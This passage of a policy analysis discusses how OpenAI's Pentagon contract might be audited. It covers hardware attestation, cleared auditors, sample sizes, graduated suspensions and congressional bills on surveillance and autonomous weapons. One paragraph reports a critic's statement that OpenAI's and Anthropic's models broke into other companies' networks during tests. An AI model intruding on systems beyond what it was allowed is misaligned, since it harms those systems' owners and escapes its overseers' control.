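The prototype ran a small, compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's servers. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model, uncompressed and running on a graphics processor, produced 202 tokens a second at 12 cents per 100,000. Most of the difference arose because the protected area used general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues think graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold, which would still be a lot for a service with millions of users. In 2025 this protection also didn't extend across several graphics processors,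 and the largest models need many.

On a Pentagon network, the approved image would include the model, the classifiers and their thresholds, and the logging software. A mismatch would show that someone had loaded a retrained model or changed a threshold. Another option is a Trusted Platform Module, which *AI Identity* (2026) describes as dedicated hardware that records how a server started and how its operators configured it. It would avoid most of the slowdown, but it doesn't shield a running program.

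Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker (Amazon, in the prototype), and researchers keep finding attacks on such hardware. Attestation also can't detect an unapproved server in the next room. It can show that the agreed classifier was running when the analyst asked for the home addresses, but not why the analyst wanted them.

### A cleared auditor

To learn why, someone has to compare the log with the analyst's assignment, which the Pentagon won't show OpenAI. An outside auditor with a security clearance could read both. The Pentagon and OpenAI would choose the auditor jointly, pay its fees into a fund several years in advance, and promise not to hire its staff. ZTE accepted similar limits on hiring its compliance coordinator.

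Few firms could do this work, and many of them depend on other Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon would also control the auditors' clearances and their access to compartments. A contract could forbid the Pentagon from withdrawing either in retaliation, but the auditor would struggle to prove why a clearance had lapsed.

### How many records must the auditor read?

The auditor can't read everything, so the chance of catching a breach depends on the size of the sample. If a share *p* of all records are breaches and the auditor reads *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

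1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 divided by *p*. The reading times below assume five minutes per record.

| Share of records that are breaches | Records needed for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

By the same arithmetic, an auditor who reads 3,000 records and finds no breaches can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 record in 1,000 is a breach. A system with 10 million prompts a month, roughly the recent volume on GenAI.mil, could still have almost 10,000 breaches a month.

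An auditor can read far fewer records by sampling most heavily where violations are most likely. Suppose 100 of those 10 million prompts are forbidden, and 80 of them come from a few offices that handle Americans' data and send 100,000 prompts between them. In those offices 1 prompt in 1,250 is forbidden, so the auditor needs about 3,750 records instead of 300,000. Two people could read them in a month. The auditor would probably miss the other 20, but a small random sample from everywhere else would at least stop other offices from assuming that nobody will look. Classifier alerts could also help the auditor choose which records to read, even if most of the alerts are false alarms.

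The auditor could do better still by sampling projects instead of prompts. An office might send 100,000 prompts a month but have only 60 projects a quarter. At half a day per project, one person could review all 60, including their stated purposes, in 30 working days.

All of these figures assume that auditors recognise a breach when they read it. If analysts disguise their purpose so well that the auditor recognises only one breach in ten, the sample must be ten times larger. If the auditor recognises none, or the office does its forbidden work on a system without logs, no sample is large enough. The auditor would then need other evidence, such as an embedded engineer's statement about faults in Ohio addresses, or purchase records for a file of phone locations that does not appear in any log.

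### Reports of one or two words

OpenAI's chief executive and most of its directors may not see classified details, so the auditor would send them one of three answers each quarter: "compliant", "breach" or "access refused". Without "access refused", the Pentagon could block an inspection and leave OpenAI to assume there was no breach. "Compliant" would need an agreed meaning, such as "no breach found in a sample of 3,750".

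Even the word "breach" could reveal a secret if it referred to surveillance at a named command. The public version would therefore cover the whole contract, while OpenAI's cleared compliance staff would learn which office and which rule were involved. The drawback is that the board would know something was wrong but not how serious it was, and would have to rely on its own cleared staff for advice.

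Software might eventually produce these answers. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues already releases a single result from material that each side keeps from the other. In principle, software running in a protected area could search a classified log for jobs without an authorisation number and release only the answer. But they tested models on standard benchmarks, and searching real usage logs would be a new application.

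### Consequences short of termination

Since termination is too drastic for most breaches, the contract could set out a series of steps:

1. An office with an unexplained red flag has ten working days to answer the auditor.
2. If it doesn't answer, or the auditor finds a breach, OpenAI suspends the tool for that office and the office deletes the results.
3. After a second breach, or if records disappear, OpenAI suspends related tools across the command, and the auditor informs the Pentagon's inspector general and the relevant congressional committees.
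4. OpenAI may terminate the contract if breaches continue or the Pentagon refuses access altogether.

The Pentagon's best objection is that it might lose access to a tool during an operation. The arrangement could therefore let a senior commander keep a suspended tool running for 72 hours by signing a statement that goes to the auditor and the inspector general. Commanders might sign these statements routinely, but the auditor could count how often they do.

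None of this would fully protect OpenAI from being designated a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law. A contract probably can't remove the government's power to make that designation, though Congress could exempt suppliers that exercise a right the government agreed to in a contract.

### Who should decide what is forbidden?

The Pentagon says an elected government decides which lawful military uses are acceptable. Voters can't remove Altman or Amodei as they can a president. A senior official also told Axios, according to Scientific American, that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was "unworkable." Asaro says this may be because surveillance is impossible to define in the age of AI, or because officials want the forbidden uses but don't want to admit it.

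The democratic argument is strong when the question is whether to strike a particular building, but weaker for secret programmes, because voters can't punish what they never hear about. It also doesn't justify the Pentagon breaking a term it has accepted, since an elected government is free to refuse the term and buy elsewhere.

Khlaaf objects to companies making wartime decisions about either targeting or guardrails, which she told The Intercept are "ultimately state obligations". In her other interview with The Intercept, she called for independent assessment of the risks and said that letting the labs judge life-or-death risks subverts democracy. She also doubted that the labs are fit to build guardrails, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

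The developers reply that they know where their models fail. Some in Congress are sympathetic. Senator Mark Kelly described some limits as a "reasonable thing to expect from any contractor", according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). The argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's main worry was that Claude would make mistakes. It is much weaker for a ban on surveillance, because a model that names phone owners accurately is working well, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have.

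Civil-liberties groups want Congress to decide. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Ayoub (2026) warns that military AI without oversight and safeguards could endanger civil liberties and lives. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for guardrails in this year's defence bill.

The Pentagon couldn't escape a statute by switching suppliers, as it can with a usage policy, and an engineer who reported a violation would have much better whistleblower protection. Congress is slow, however, and its wording may be as vague as any contract's. On balance, Congress should set the limits on surveillance and the requirements for human control of weapons, because these concern everyone's rights. Developers could still add contract terms about what their models can't do reliably.

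### Which public body could inspect?

| Inspector | What it can obtain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's inspector general | Classified records, including assignments | The President can dismiss the office's head |
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings and reports required by law | They depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them |
| Weapons reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Design and test evidence before a weapon is fielded | They don't cover surveillance |

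The weapons reviews have the most demanding formal requirements. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, explains that three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before deployment. One of the officials at the development stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for an "urgent military need".

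Under the act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must now notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and give its reasons in unclassified form. It doesn't have to tell them if it later extends the waiver.

The same act orders a Pentagon team to write a standard assessment for AI models by June 2027 and to assess major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a phone-location tool built for an office of forty analysts could escape assessment. Basumallik and colleagues fear that some of the most consequential systems will.

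The inspector general is the best choice among existing bodies. The office can already demand the assignment, and it doesn't sell AI or run military operations. Congress could require it to audit a sample of AI contracts each year and to send suppliers the short answers described above. Cleared private auditors could do much of the reading. Because a president can dismiss an inspector general, the committees should get the same reports at the same time.

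### What Congress is considering

Several Democrats have proposed limits since the dispute with Anthropic. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office (2026) announced her AI Guardrails Act in March. It would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a similar bill in June without cosponsors and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill.

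The limits with the best chance of becoming law are in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of that bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee finished the draft on 10 June and largely followed a proposal by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. Slotkin saw the inclusion of these limits as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

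The Senate draft would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to stop them. It would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a repository of system failures and near misses. The provision most useful to an auditor would require weapons systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could then examine those records after a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

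The draft is weaker on surveillance. Liang finds it less specific about domestic spying than the other Democratic bills. Rocco writes in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the draft does require privacy impact assessments. An assessment might make an office explain why it bought phone location data, but it wouldn't forbid searching the data.

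The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and requires procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate text was still the committee's version when Cooper and Burke compared the two bills in October (2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the legislation in early December.

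President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version, so the two sides may soon disagree about which version applies. Good rules would also need people to apply them. The Senate draft would give the office that tests weapons more work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

No provision these sources describe would let a developer audit the Pentagon or suspend service to it. If the Senate text became law, it would mostly help by creating records that an inspector general could demand.

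### Would the White House accord's auditors check government use?

AI developers probably can't enforce usage policies once their engineers work inside government customers. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. They have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

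The published commitments concern how models behave. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for auditors to "monitor model safety" and for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". It doesn't mention how customers use the models, and an auditor without clearance couldn't examine classified use anyway. Michael, who fought Anthropic's restrictions, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies, so he would have a say in any attempt to extend the audits to the Pentagon.

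OpenAI could still ask its new auditor to check whether the company is keeping its side of the Pentagon agreement. With one or two cleared staff, the auditor could confirm that the promised classifiers are running, that a cleared person reads the alerts, and that every embedded engineer knows whom to tell about a problem. These checks would not require reading any of the Pentagon's prompts.
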